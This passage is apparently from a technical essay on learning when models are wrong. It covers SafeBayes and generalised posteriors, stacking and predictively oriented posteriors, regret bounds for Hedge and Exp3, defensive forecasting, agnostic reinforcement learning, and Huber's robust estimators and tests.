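In the coin examples, the mixture loses to a forecaster outside the class. A mixture can also beat every hypothesis in the class on log loss and still do badly at the task the learner wanted it for. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found this in linear regression, which models a number $Y$ as a weighted sum of measurements $X_1,X_2,\dots$ plus random noise.

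Their learner averaged over models that used anything from 0 to 50 measurements. Every model assumed that the noise has the same variance at every data point, which was the only false assumption. A simulated fair coin toss determined which of two cases generated each point. In one case, all the measurements and $Y$ were exactly zero. In the other, the measurements were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and $Y$ was $0.1(X_1+X_2+X_3+X_4)$ plus noise with variance 1/20. The model with four measurements contained the correct weights, and the best hypothesis combined them with a noise variance of 1/40, the average over the two cases.

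Although the points at zero lie exactly on the line that the learner should find, its squared prediction error was about three times that of the best hypothesis up to about 100 data points, averaged over 30 runs. The posterior put most of its weight on models with far too many measurements. It eventually recovered, but much later when the class included models with up to 100 measurements instead of 50. In a control experiment with the same noise variance at every point, the standard Bayesian method performed excellently, and the additional models did not make it worse.

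Over the same stretch of data, the mixture had a lower total log loss than the best single hypothesis. In Grünwald and van Ommen's explanation, a complicated model can fit the points at zero with a very small predicted variance, which gains it a lot of log score on half of the data. Its predictions are off on the other half, but it loses less there than it gains. An average over many such models scores well even though each of them may be worse than the best hypothesis. If a single hypothesis in this class has a log loss close to the best possible, its squared error is also close to the best possible. This need not hold for an average of hypotheses, which may resemble none of them.

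A surprisingly good log score can be a sign that the model is wrong. If the data came from a hypothesis drawn from the prior, the mixture would have at most an $e^{-K}$ chance of beating that hypothesis by $K$ or more in total log loss. In the run that Grünwald and van Ommen plot, the mixture beat the best hypothesis by more than 30 after about 90 data points, which should almost never happen under the learner's own assumptions.

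Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that they chose the data to cause trouble, and say that whether the effect occurs in real data needs further study. The effect was weaker when the points at zero varied slightly, and one standard prior avoided it until the share of points at zero rose. Common alternatives to Bayesian methods for choosing a model, including several forms of cross-validation, also had severe problems with these data. However often this case arises, a learner with a low log loss may still do badly at other goals. For example, a policy with a rare, hidden failure can look as good as a safe one on all the data so far.

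### Slowing the learner down

Grünwald and van Ommen's repair is to let the data count for less. Let $\pi(\theta)$ be the prior weight of a hypothesis $\theta$, and $p_\theta(x_{1:n})$ the probability that it gave to the data. The generalised posterior raises this probability to a power $\eta$, the learning rate, before the usual update:

$$\pi_\eta(\theta\mid x_{1:n})\ \propto\ p_\theta(x_{1:n})^{\eta}\,\pi(\theta).$$

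With $\eta=1$ this is Bayes' rule, and with $\eta=0$ the learner never learns anything. Values in between keep it from committing too early.

The best rate depends on the unknown truth, so the learner has to find it from the data. Choosing the rate that gives the mixture the lowest total log loss, as a Bayesian naturally would, picks a value near 1 and does not help, because it rewards the same averages that predict well even though the hypotheses in them do not. Grünwald and van Ommen's algorithm, SafeBayes, changes the score so that an average does well only if the hypotheses in it do. For each rate in a list from 1 down to $2^{-8}$, it goes through the data in order. At each point it computes the posterior from the earlier points and records the expected log loss of predicting with a single hypothesis drawn from that posterior. It then selects the rate with the lowest total.

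In the experiments with the wrong noise assumption, SafeBayes consistently chose learning rates below 1 and quickly found the right four measurements. It needed about twice as many data points as in the control experiment to reach the same squared error, which is the best one could expect when half of the points carry almost no information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes predicted slightly worse than standard Bayes. Grünwald had earlier proved that a version of the method converges on the best hypothesis, but only if the probabilities that any two hypotheses give to the same outcome never differ by more than a fixed factor. Normal distributions violate this condition, so the evidence for the regression case is experimental.

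A learning rate does little to keep the two-coin learner undecided. It multiplies the log-odds, so a rate of 0.4 reduces 40.5 to about 16, still odds of about ten million to one. To stay undecided after 10,000 flips, the learner would need a rate of around 0.01, and a smaller one later. SafeBayes does not consistently favor such a rate, because when the coin is fair, both hypotheses have the same expected log loss, and so does a hypothesis drawn from the posterior, whatever the learning rate.

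Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with three other ways of choosing the rate by how often a learner's stated range of plausible hypotheses contains the best one. Misspecification can also make the posterior's width wrong, even when it settles in the right place, so a range that should contain the best hypothesis 95% of the time may do so far less often. One of the three methods matches the information the generalised posterior gains from the data to a reference, and another matches its spread to that of a resampling procedure. The third, by Syring and Martin, treats the observed data as if they were the whole population, estimates how often the range would contain the best hypothesis, and adjusts the rate until that matches the stated percentage.

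Of the four methods Wu and Martin compared, Syring and Martin's was the most reliable across sample sizes and degrees of misspecification. This is not surprising, since it is the only one designed to directly target the quantity Wu and Martin measured. Wu and Martin also found cases in which the model was too wrong for any of the methods to succeed.

### Choosing the best average instead of the best hypothesis

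All these repairs look for the best single hypothesis, but in the two-coin case neither hypothesis is any good. Their equally weighted average is exactly right. A method called stacking looks for such averages by choosing the weights that give the combined forecast the best score, usually on data that was not used to fit the hypotheses. With 5,050 heads in 10,000 flips, stacking by log loss puts a weight of 0.525 on the 0.6 coin and 0.475 on the other. The combined forecast is 0.505, so the learner declines both tickets. As the number of fair flips grows, the forecast approaches 0.5.

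A learner could get the same effect from Bayes' rule by adding every average of its hypotheses to the class. For the two coins, this means adding every chance between 0.4 and 0.6. Grünwald and van Ommen note that a class closed under averaging cannot produce the kind of failure they found in regression. But in regression the learner would need hypotheses whose noise follows a mixture of any number of normal distributions, which they consider impractical.

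McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, keep the original class and change the target of the posterior. Their starting point is that Bayes' rule solves a minimisation problem. Among all distributions $Q$ over the hypotheses, the Bayes posterior is the one that minimises

$$-\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}E_{\theta\sim Q}\big[\ln p_\theta(x_t)\big]+\frac{D(Q\,\|\,\pi)}{n},$$

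where $\pi$ is the prior. The first term is the average log loss of the individual hypotheses, and the second penalises distance from the prior. The second term fades as $n$ grows, and the first is smallest when $Q$ puts all its weight on the best hypothesis. The predictively oriented posterior minimises instead

$$-\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln E_{\theta\sim Q}\big[p_\theta(x_t)\big]+\frac{D(Q\,\|\,\pi)}{n}.$$

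The average is now inside the logarithm, so the first term is the log loss of the combined forecast.

The two coins show what this changes. Let $q$ be the weight on the 0.6 coin, and suppose that heads and tails are equally common. The first term of the Bayesian expression is then 0.714 for every $q$, so a small imbalance in the data is enough to push the weight to one end. In the second expression, the first term is

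$$-\tfrac12\ln(0.4+0.2q)-\tfrac12\ln(0.6-0.2q),$$

which has its minimum of 0.693 at $q=\tfrac12$. More data make the learner surer of the equal split.

The new posterior settles on the true hypothesis if there is one, just as the Bayes posterior does. Otherwise, its weights stay spread out, roughly in proportion to the share of the data that each hypothesis describes best. McLatchie and colleagues argue that this is closer to how scientists reason when they know a theory is imperfect. The Standard Model of particle physics does not correctly predict the magnetic moment of the muon, and more measurements of the same kind do not make physicists surer of any one setting of the model's parameters.

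The new posterior takes more computation than the Bayes posterior. A Bayesian learner can update its posterior with each new observation and then discard the observation, but the new posterior has no such update rule and must be recomputed from the whole data set. It also has no explicit formula, even for simple models. In *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors*, McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026) derive an approximation whose density can be computed at any point, which allows standard sampling methods, and apply it to spatial data, physics simulations and epidemiology. They say these posteriors predict better than the Bayes posterior "under some regularity conditions".

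The theory assumes that the data come from one unknown distribution, a much stronger assumption than the log-loss bound requires. Stacking with fixed weights has the same weakness. If a learner applies it to the two coins after the first 1,023 flips of the doubling runs, a third of them heads, it puts all its weight on the 0.4 coin just before a run of 1,024 heads.

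## Adversarial online learning

The bound on a Bayes mixture's total log loss holds on every sequence, even one chosen by an adversary. Adversarial online learning looks for the same kind of guarantee under other losses, such as the number of mistakes or the money lost on bets. Such a learner stores a weight for each rival it wants to match, or a running total of its own past errors, rather than a set of models. Supporters of this approach can reasonably ask why a learner should describe what nature might do if a guarantee can cover all of it.

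### Why the learner has to randomise

Suppose a learner has to guess each flip of a coin, and an opponent who knows its method picks the flips. If the method is deterministic, the opponent can work out each guess and pick the other side, so the learner makes 10,000 mistakes in 10,000 flips. Either "always heads" or "always tails" would be right at least half the time, so the learner's hindsight regret is at least 5,000. A Bayesian learner that always guesses the likelier side is also vulnerable.

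If the learner chooses each guess by flipping its own fair coin, the opponent can make it wrong only half the time. This assumes that the opponent may know the method and its probabilities, but not the result of the current random draw. But random guessing does not guarantee low regret. If all 10,000 flips the learner is predicting come up heads, it makes about 5,000 mistakes, while "always heads" makes none. The learner has to move its probabilities towards the rivals that do well, slowly enough that the opponent cannot exploit the changes.

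### Hedge

The standard algorithm for this is Hedge, also called exponential weights. It competes with $N$ experts, each of which can be a fixed action, a forecaster or a policy. Each expert has a loss between 0 and 1 in each round, and the learner fixes a learning rate $\eta > 0$ in advance.

1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick one expert at random, with probability equal to its share of the total weight, and do what it recommends.
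3. Observe the loss of every expert in that round.
4. Multiply the weight of each expert with loss $\ell$ by $e^{-\eta\ell}$, and return to step 2.

*Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves a regret bound for Hedge by tracking the total weight, and a slightly sharper version of the argument goes as follows. Let $W_t$ be the total weight at the start of round $t$, $p_t(i)$ the probability of picking expert $i$, $\ell_t(i)$ its loss, and $\bar\ell_t$ the learner's expected loss. Then

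$$\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t}=\sum_i p_t(i)\,e^{-\eta\ell_t(i)}\ \le\ e^{-\eta\bar\ell_t+\eta^2/8}.$$

The inequality is Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about random quantities that stay within a fixed range. The total weight starts at $N$. After $T$ rounds it is at least the weight of the best expert, $e^{-\eta L^*}$, where $L^*$ is that expert's total loss. Multiplying the inequalities for all rounds together and taking logarithms gives

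$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bar\ell_t-L^*\ \le\ \frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

A low learning rate makes the first term large, because the learner takes a long time to find the best expert. A high rate makes the second term large, because the learner reacts too strongly to each loss. The bound is smallest at $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, where the two terms are equal and sum to $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$. *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) credits this result to Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire.

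On the coin whose flips came in runs of doubling length, a learner using Laplace's rule guessed wrong 341 times out of 1,023. If one of 16 experts always predicts a repeat of the last flip, that expert makes at most ten mistakes, so Hedge makes at most about 48 on average.

The ticket example shows what a learner can achieve without a credal set. When tickets cost 0.55, the learner uses Hedge to choose between buying heads, buying tails and declining. Over 10,000 rounds, its regret is at most about 74. If the coin is fair, it loses at most 74 on average, while the Bayesian learner with only the 0.4 and 0.6 coins lost about 480. If the chance of heads is always 0.6, it earns at least 426 on average. A maximin learner whose only hypothesis is the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 would decline every ticket and earn nothing in either case. That learner has an advantage when the chance of heads varies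 within the interval, because it can't lose money, whereas Hedge may lose up to 74 while it learns.

### Why log loss costs so much less

With 16 experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound on Hedge's regret is about 118, and it grows with the number of rounds. Under log loss, a Bayes mixture of 16 hypotheses loses at most $\ln 16\approx 2.8$ nats (the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural) more than the best of them, however many rounds there are. The two numbers measure different things, so their ratio has no meaning.

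The two algorithms update the weights in the same way if the loss is log loss and $\eta$ is 1. The factor $e^{-\eta\ell}$ is then the probability that the expert gave to what happened, so step 4 is Bayes' rule. They differ in how the learner uses the weights. With a mixture, the learner forecasts the weighted average of the experts' forecasts, and its loss is exactly the logarithm of the factor by which the total weight falls. The proof then needs no inequality, and the term that grows with $T$ disappears.

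Averaging forecasts gives a lower expected loss than picking one at random. If two equally weighted experts give heads probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, following one of them at random gives an average log loss of 1.20 nats, while announcing their average, 0.5, gives 0.69. A learner that must guess heads or tails cannot announce an average. Averaging also reduces squared error. For probability forecasts of a yes-or-no event, the tutorial *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) shows that a learner's total squared error can be kept within $\tfrac12\ln N$ of that of the best of $N$ experts, which is about 1.4 for 16 experts.

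For outright guesses, some growth in regret is unavoidable. If the coin flips are fair and random, every learner makes 5,000 mistakes on average over 10,000 rounds. The better of "always heads" and "always tails" makes about 4,960 on average, so every learner has an average regret of about 40. Hedge's regret bound for two experts over the same number of rounds is about 59.

### When the learner sees only its own loss

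Hedge requires the loss of every expert, but a learner that recommends a film or prescribes a drug usually observes only the result of the film or drug it chose. Learning theorists call this bandit feedback, and the Exp3 algorithm adapts Hedge to it by estimating the missing losses.

When Exp3 plays an action with probability $p$ and observes a loss $\ell$, it records $\ell/p$ for that action and 0 for every other action. If an action has a loss of 0.6 and the learner plays it with probability 0.1, the learner records 6 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.6. The estimates are right on average, and Exp3 uses them in Hedge's weight update. But they vary widely, because a rarely played action receives a very large estimate when it is played.

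*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) bounds Exp3's regret by $\sqrt{7Tk\ln k}$ for $k$ actions and $T$ rounds. With 16 actions and 10,000 rounds this is about 1,760, or 15 times Hedge's bound. Against a million experts, Hedge's bound over 10,000 rounds is 263, while Exp3's bound for a million actions is far above 10,000, the most any learner could lose. Kosoy and Pathak note that such guarantees are hopeless for large finite classes of policies, and that impossibility results exist for infinite ones. An agnostic guarantee against a very large class is therefore often useless when the learner sees only the results of its own actions, although it is easy to get when the learner sees every outcome.

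### Forecasts that survive any bettor

Someone who relies on a forecaster may care less about its regret than about whether it is calibrated, meaning that events it gives a probability of 0.7 happen about 70% of the time. A deterministic forecaster can't guarantee calibration. The statistician Philip Dawid described an opponent who picks heads whenever the forecast probability of heads is below 0.5 and tails otherwise, so the forecasts never match the observed frequencies.

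Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a randomised forecaster can be calibrated on any sequence. Defensive forecasting, which Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, introduced, gives a simple way to see how. It treats each forecast $p$ as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the coin lands heads. Before the forecast, a bettor announces a function $S$, where $S(p)$ is the number of tickets it will buy at price $p$, and a negative number means that it will sell. If $y$ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the bettor gains

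$$S(p)\,(y-p).$$

Vovk and colleagues assume that $S$ is continuous, so it cannot go from buying to selling without passing through zero. If there is a price at which the bettor would not trade, the forecaster announces it and the bettor gains nothing. If the bettor would buy at every price, the forecaster announces 1, and the tickets can't pay more than they cost. If the bettor would sell at every price, the forecaster announces 0. So the bettor's money never grows, whatever the outcomes are.

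One bettor can combine many strategies. It can split its money equally among sixteen of them and bet each share separately, never staking more than the share contains. Because the total never grows, no share can grow to more than 16 times its starting size. To make its forecasts calibrated, the forecaster plays against bettors who each watch one range of forecasts. For example, one of them buys tickets when the price is near 0.6 if heads has come up more often than such prices implied.

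Against Dawid's opponent, these forecasts approach 0.5. They may fall just below it on the rounds that come up heads and just above it on the others, but these differences are too small to detect when forecasts are measured with limited precision. To pass a test with a sharp threshold, the forecaster must randomize. Perdomo and Recht describe a method that randomly rounds each forecast to one of the two nearest grid points, with the nearer point more likely. On a grid with steps of 0.05, a forecast of 0.89 becomes 0.90 with probability 0.8 and 0.85 with probability 0.2, so the average is still 0.89. The opponent does not know which number the forecaster will announce. With a suitable grid, the total calibration error over $T$ rounds is of order $T^{2/3}$, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ for Hedge's regret.

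Vovk and colleagues tried a version of defensive forecasting on 1,000 random fair flips, then 1,000 tails, then 1,000 heads. The method chooses a forecast for which the past errors of similar forecasts cancel out. On the fair flips, its forecasts were almost the same as those of Laplace's rule. It reacted fairly quickly to the run of tails, and during the run of heads its forecasts paused around 0.5 before rising towards 1.

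Perdomo and Recht go further and argue that a forecaster needs no beliefs about the future, because correcting past errors is enough. Their forecaster keeps a running summary of its errors and picks each forecast to offset them. If a decision-maker chooses the best action for each announced probability, its total loss over $T$ rounds exceeds that of the best fixed action by at most about $2B\sqrt{2T}$, where $B$ is the most that the outcome can change an action's loss. The proof requires the consequences of the chosen action to change continuously with the forecast. Buying a ticket whenever the forecast exceeds 0.55 violates this condition, since a tiny change in the forecast can switch the decision, so a learner that bets this way has to randomise.

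These guarantees are only as strong as the test the forecaster aims to pass. If the test requires the average forecast to match the overall share of heads, Perdomo and Recht's method predicts with certainty that the last outcome will repeat. On the sequence heads, tails, heads, tails, it is wrong every time, but its average forecast is never more than $1/T$ from the share of heads. Forecasting 0.5 every time is also calibrated on this sequence, although the alternating pattern is easy to predict. Perdomo and Recht accept this, and say that no algorithm can guarantee in advance that the benchmark will fit the data.

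### When the environment reacts

Hindsight regret is a fair measure if the learner's actions don't affect later rounds, as in weather forecasting. If the environment reacts to the learner, the rival used for comparison would have faced a different sequence.

Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds. Each gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The opponent plays tit for tat. A learner that always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. Its hindsight regret is zero, because defecting was the better reply to each move the opponent made. Yet always cooperating would have earned 300, since the opponent would have cooperated too. Arora and colleagues define policy regret as the difference between the learner's loss and the loss the best rival would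 have had if the environment had reacted to the rival's moves. In this example, policy regret is 196.

No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every environment. With two actions, any learner plays one of them first with probability at least one half. The environment can assign a loss of 1 in every later round if the learner starts with that action, and no loss if it starts with the other. The learner then loses at least about $T/2$ on average, while the best fixed action loses nothing. Its hindsight regret is still zero, because after the first round both actions always have the same loss. Minimizing hindsight regret can even favour bad behaviour, since a learner can get zero regret by causing the environment to make all actions equally bad.

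A guarantee is possible if the environment's reactions depend only on the last $m$ rounds. Arora and colleagues let a bandit algorithm such as Exp3 choose an action, repeat the action for a block of rounds, and then give the algorithm the block's average loss. Choices from earlier blocks can then affect only the first $m$ rounds of each block. With blocks of about $T^{1/3}$ rounds, the policy regret is of order $T^{2/3}$. The learner doesn't need a model of the environment, but the guarantee assumes this limited memory, which rules out environments where a single mistake can do permanent damage.

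### Long episodes

Reinforcement learning often divides time into episodes of $H$ steps, in which each action affects the states that follow. The learner's rivals are then policies that say what to do in every state. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, study a learner that shares its environment with an opponent whose actions it can't see. They prove that over $K$ episodes, the regret against the best policy in hindsight is, in the worst case, at least of order

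$$\min\{\sqrt{2^H K},\,K\}.$$

The proof uses an environment that works like a combination lock. Each step has two states and two actions, and the learner gets the high reward only if all $H$ of its actions are right. A secret string of $H$ bits, the same in every episode, determines the right action in each state. In every episode, the opponent randomly chooses which state the correct path passes through at each step, so the states look like fair coin flips whatever the learner does, and the learner finds out nothing until the end of the episode. It has to search through $2^H$ combinations, more than a billion when $H$ is 30, while the best policy in hindsight takes the right actions in every episode.

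A robust Markov decision process is equivalent to a game of this kind, with nature as the opponent. Appel and Kosoy give the lower bound as their reason for measuring maximin regret instead. The difficulty comes from the opponent's hidden influence on the states. If the opponent can change only the rewards, learners can achieve a hindsight regret that grows with $\sqrt K$ and only polynomially with $H$. Tian and colleagues report that achieving low hindsight regret is still computationally hard if the learner sees the opponent's actions.

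They therefore lower the benchmark to the minimax value, the most that a learner who knew the game could guarantee against any opponent. Their algorithm runs an exponential-weights learner in each state and has regret of order $K^{2/3}$ against this value. In *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) reduce the regret to order $\sqrt K$ against a stricter benchmark, the value of a game in which the opponent may use, in each state, only the strategies it actually used there. If the opponent never changes its strategy, regret against this benchmark is the same as hindsight regret.

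Learners that work state by state can fall behind a changing opponent. Suppose a state brings no loss in the first 990,000 of a million episodes and a loss of 1 in each of the last 10,000. A running average for that state never rises above 0.01, so over those last episodes the estimated losses passed back to earlier steps total at most 100, when the real total is 10,000. The new algorithm avoids this by keeping a large collection of guesses about the future losses from every state and weighting them by how well they do over whole episodes. Liu and colleagues say that it isn't computationally efficient. The algorithm doesn't need a set of models of the world, but with 1,000 episodes of ten steps and two states per step, its collection of guesses can have about $10^{80}$ members, too many for any computer to store.

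Long episodes are a problem even without an opponent. In agnostic reinforcement learning, the environment is fixed but unknown, and the learner has to find a policy that is nearly as good as the best one in a given class. It doesn't assume that the class contains the optimal policy for the environment. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, start from a known lower bound. For some classes, coming within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy takes at least on the order of

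$$\frac{\min\{A^H,\ |\Pi|,\ SA\}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, where $A$ is the number of actions, $S$ the number of states and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies in the class. Simple methods nearly achieve this. The learner can try every policy, learn about every state, or act at random and judge each policy by the episodes that happen to agree with it.

Some policy classes are much easier to learn. Suppose there are two actions, and each policy takes action 1 in one state and action 0 everywhere else. A learner can test all of these policies with only $H$ exploratory ones, each taking action 1 in every state at one step. This requires about $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, or $27{,}000/\varepsilon^2$ when $H$ is 30. Jia and colleagues measure this simplicity by spanning capacity, the largest number of state-action pairs that a class's policies can reach at a single step in any deterministic environment.

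If the learner has a simulator that it can start from any state, the spanning capacity determines whether learning is feasible. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the number of samples needed is at most proportional to

$$\frac{H\,\mathfrak{C}(\Pi)}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta},$$

where $\mathfrak{C}(\Pi)$ is the spanning capacity and $\delta$ the permitted chance of failure. A learner that has to act in the real environment from the beginning of each episode is worse off. Jia and colleagues construct a class with a small spanning capacity that such a learner can't learn in any polynomial number of episodes. They also give an algorithm, POPLER, that succeeds if the class has a further property, which they call the sunflower property.

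Letting the learner start episodes from varied states doesn't remove the difficulty, according to *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025). A classical algorithm, PSDP, uses such starts to learn the last step first, then works backwards. Its guarantee relies on policy completeness, which means roughly that for every policy in the class and every step, the class also contains the best possible change to that policy at that step. Without this assumption, no algorithm can learn every class from a reasonable number of samples, and PSDP can need a number of samples exponential in $H$ even when the class contains the optimal policy. Policy completeness depends on the environment as well as the class, so a learner that relies on it again assumes something about a world it may be unable to describe.

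## Huber's contamination neighbourhoods and robust decisions

Guarantees that assume nothing about the data become weak when the learner's actions affect what happens next. Robust statistics, the study of methods that still work when a model is slightly wrong, assumes a little more. The learner has a model it expects to be wrong and sets a limit on how wrong it can be. The distributions within that limit form a credal set, and the learner looks for the method with the best worst case over the set.

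### A model that is right about most of the data

Peter Huber introduced the standard version in 1964. Each observation comes from an assumed model $P$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and from some other distribution $Q$ with probability $\varepsilon$, so its distribution is

$$F=(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon Q.$$

The learner knows $P$ and $\varepsilon$ but nothing about $Q$, which might represent typing errors, a faulty instrument or an adversary. As $Q$ ranges over all distributions, $F$ ranges over a credal set, the contamination neighbourhood of $P$. The probability of an event $A$ is lowest if the contamination never produces $A$ and highest if it always does:

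$$(1-\varepsilon)P(A)\ \le\ F(A)\ \le\ (1-\varepsilon)P(A)+\varepsilon.$$

The lower expectation of a quantity $f$ puts all of the contamination on the worst outcome:

$$\underline{E}(f)=(1-\varepsilon)E_P[f]+\varepsilon\min f.$$

If $P$ is a fair coin and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the interval in the ticket example. A heads ticket bought at 0.55 loses 0.05 on average under the fair coin and 0.55 at worst, so its lower expectation is $0.8\times(-0.05)+0.2\times(-0.55)=-0.15$, as before. The learner computes this from one average and one minimum, without searching through the set.

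If $f$ is unbounded below, the lower expectation is minus infinity for any $\varepsilon$ above zero. So even a tiny share of bad data can move the average of an unbounded quantity by any amount.

### Estimating a centre from bad data

Suppose a learner estimates the centre of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 by averaging $n$ measurements. The average has variance $1/n$. If 5% of the measurements come from a faulty instrument with the same centre but a standard deviation of 10, the variance of a single measurement is $0.95\times1+0.05\times100=5.95$, and the variance of the average is $5.95/n$. This variance grows without limit as the faulty instrument's standard deviation increases.

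Huber's estimator limits how far any one measurement can pull the result. It is the value $T$ at which the measurements' distances from $T$, cut off at $k$ in either direction, add up to zero:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(-k,\ \min(k,\ x_i-T)\big)=0.$$

The measurements $-0.5$, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 30 have an average of 6.2 and a median of 0.4. Huber's estimate with $k=1.4$ is 0.6, because the differences between the measurements and 0.6, capped at 1.4 in size, are $-1.1$, $-0.4$, $-0.2$, 0.3 and 1.4, which sum to zero. It would still be 0.6 if the last measurement were 3,000.

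A large $k$ makes the estimator behave like the average, and a $k$ close to zero makes it behave like the median. Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, derives the best compromise. For contamination that is symmetric around the centre, the variance times $n$ approaches at most

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)E_P[\psi^2]+\varepsilon k^2}{(1-\varepsilon)^2\,P(|x|<k)^2},$$

where $\psi$ is the cut-off distance from the true centre. The worst contamination always lands outside the cut-off, where it contributes the full $k^2$. The value of $k$ that minimises this bound solves

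$$\frac{2\varphi(k)}{k}-2\Phi(-k)=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon},$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(-k)$ is the probability that it gives to values below $-k$. For $\varepsilon=0.05$, $k$ is about 1.40 and the worst-case variance is 1.26. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, they are 1.14 and 1.49. The table compares the estimators at $\varepsilon=0.05$, with each variance multiplied by $n$.

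| Estimator | No contamination | 5% with standard deviation 10 | Worst symmetric 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 5.95 | unlimited |
| Huber's, $k=1.40$ | 1.05 | 1.23 | 1.26 |
| Median | 1.57 | 1.72 | 1.74 |

With the faulty instrument, the average needs nearly five times as many measurements as Huber's estimator to be equally precise. With clean data, Huber's estimator needs only about 5% more measurements than the average.

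No estimator has a better worst case, because the neighbourhood contains a least favourable distribution for which 1.26 is the lowest possible variance. Its density is 0.95 times the normal density within $k$ of the centre and falls off exponentially outside. Huber's estimator is the maximum likelihood estimator for this distribution, which means it picks the centre that makes the data most probable. A statistician who was sure that the data came from this distribution would therefore use the same estimator as one who kept the whole set. Donoho and Montanari (2015) state the general result that the best worst-case variance is 1 divided by the smallest Fisher information in the set, where Fisher information measures how much can be learned about the centre from an observation.

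### An error that more data cannot remove

The optimality result requires the contamination to be symmetric around the unknown centre, a restriction with "serious practical limitations" according to the course notes *Optimally Bounding the GES (Hampel's Problem)* (2015). If all the bad measurements can fall on one side, every estimator has a bias that does not shrink with more data.

Contamination can cause an estimation error that more data cannot remove. Take two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centred at $-b$ and $b$. At each point, take the higher of the two densities and multiply it by $1-\varepsilon$. For one value of $b$, the result is a probability distribution that belongs to the contamination neighbourhoods of both normals. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, that value is 0.066. Data from this distribution are equally consistent with both centres, so any estimate will be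 off by at least 0.066 in one of the two cases.

Loh shows that the median achieves this limit, while Huber's estimator can be off by about 0.088. With 400 measurements, the median's random error has a standard deviation of about 0.066, so above 400 the contamination matters more than the sample size.

Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, extend the argument to measurements made up of $p$ numbers. They prove that no estimator of the centre can guarantee a squared error below the order of

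$$\max\Big(\frac pn,\ \varepsilon^2\Big).$$

The first term is the usual error from a finite sample, and the second does not depend on $n$. Ignoring constants, contamination adds little to the error as long as there are fewer than about $\sqrt{np}$ bad observations. With 10,000 observations of 100 numbers each, the limit is 1,000. If we instead take the median of each of the 100 numbers separately, the limit is only about 100.

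Tukey's median reaches the optimal rate. A point's depth is the smallest share of the data on one side of any hyperplane through it, and Tukey's median is the point with the greatest depth. Methods of this kind become hard to compute as $p$ grows. Chen and colleagues use a similar definition to estimate covariances, and recommend it in practice only up to about ten dimensions.

### Tests that limit each observation

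The same precaution applies to choosing between two hypotheses, $P_0$ and $P_1$. The classical test multiplies the density ratios $p_1(x)/p_0(x)$ of all the observations, and a Bayesian learner multiplies its odds by the same ratios. Huber (1965) pointed out in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* that a single ratio near zero or infinity can determine the result.

Let $P_0$ and $P_1$ be normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and centres 0 and 1. An observation of 10 multiplies the odds in favour of $P_1$ by about 13,000, which cancels the evidence of 19 typical observations from $P_0$. Huber's test limits each ratio to a range from $c'$ to $c''$:

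$$\pi(x)=\max\Big(c',\ \min\Big(c'',\ \frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}\Big)\Big).$$

When $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the limits are 0.39 and 2.59. The observation of 10 now multiplies the odds by only 2.59, enough to cancel about three typical observations.

The limits come from a least favourable pair of distributions, one from each neighbourhood. The first, $Q_0$, consists of 95% of $P_0$, with the remaining 5% placed on observations above 1.45, which favour $P_1$ most strongly. The second, $Q_1$, is its mirror image. The ordinary likelihood ratio between $Q_1$ and $Q_0$ is $\pi(x)$. The test's chances of error are highest when the data come from these two distributions, so the error rates calculated for them are upper bounds for every distribution in the two sets.

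Huber and Strassen (1973), in *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities*, found when such a pair exists. Let $w(A)$ be the upper probability of $A$, the highest probability that any member of a set gives to it. Their condition is that for any two events

$$w(A\cup B)+w(A\cap B)\ \le\ w(A)+w(B).$$

If both sets satisfy the condition, the best worst-case test is an ordinary likelihood ratio test between one fixed distribution from each set. The condition is also, in a certain sense, necessary. A credal set that fails it may have no single pair of distributions that works for every test. Contamination neighbourhoods satisfy the condition, as do total variation neighbourhoods, which contain every distribution that gives each event a probability within $\varepsilon$ of the model's. Buja explains that an upper probability of $(1-\varepsilon)P(A)+\varepsilon+\delta$, capped at 1,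 describes a neighbourhood that combines both kinds of error.

Huber's test also needs the exact densities $p_0$ and $p_1$. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (2021) points out that if the learner has only a sample from each hypothesis and uses the empirical distributions instead, every value that appears in just one sample has a likelihood ratio of zero or infinity, which makes the least favourable pair useless.

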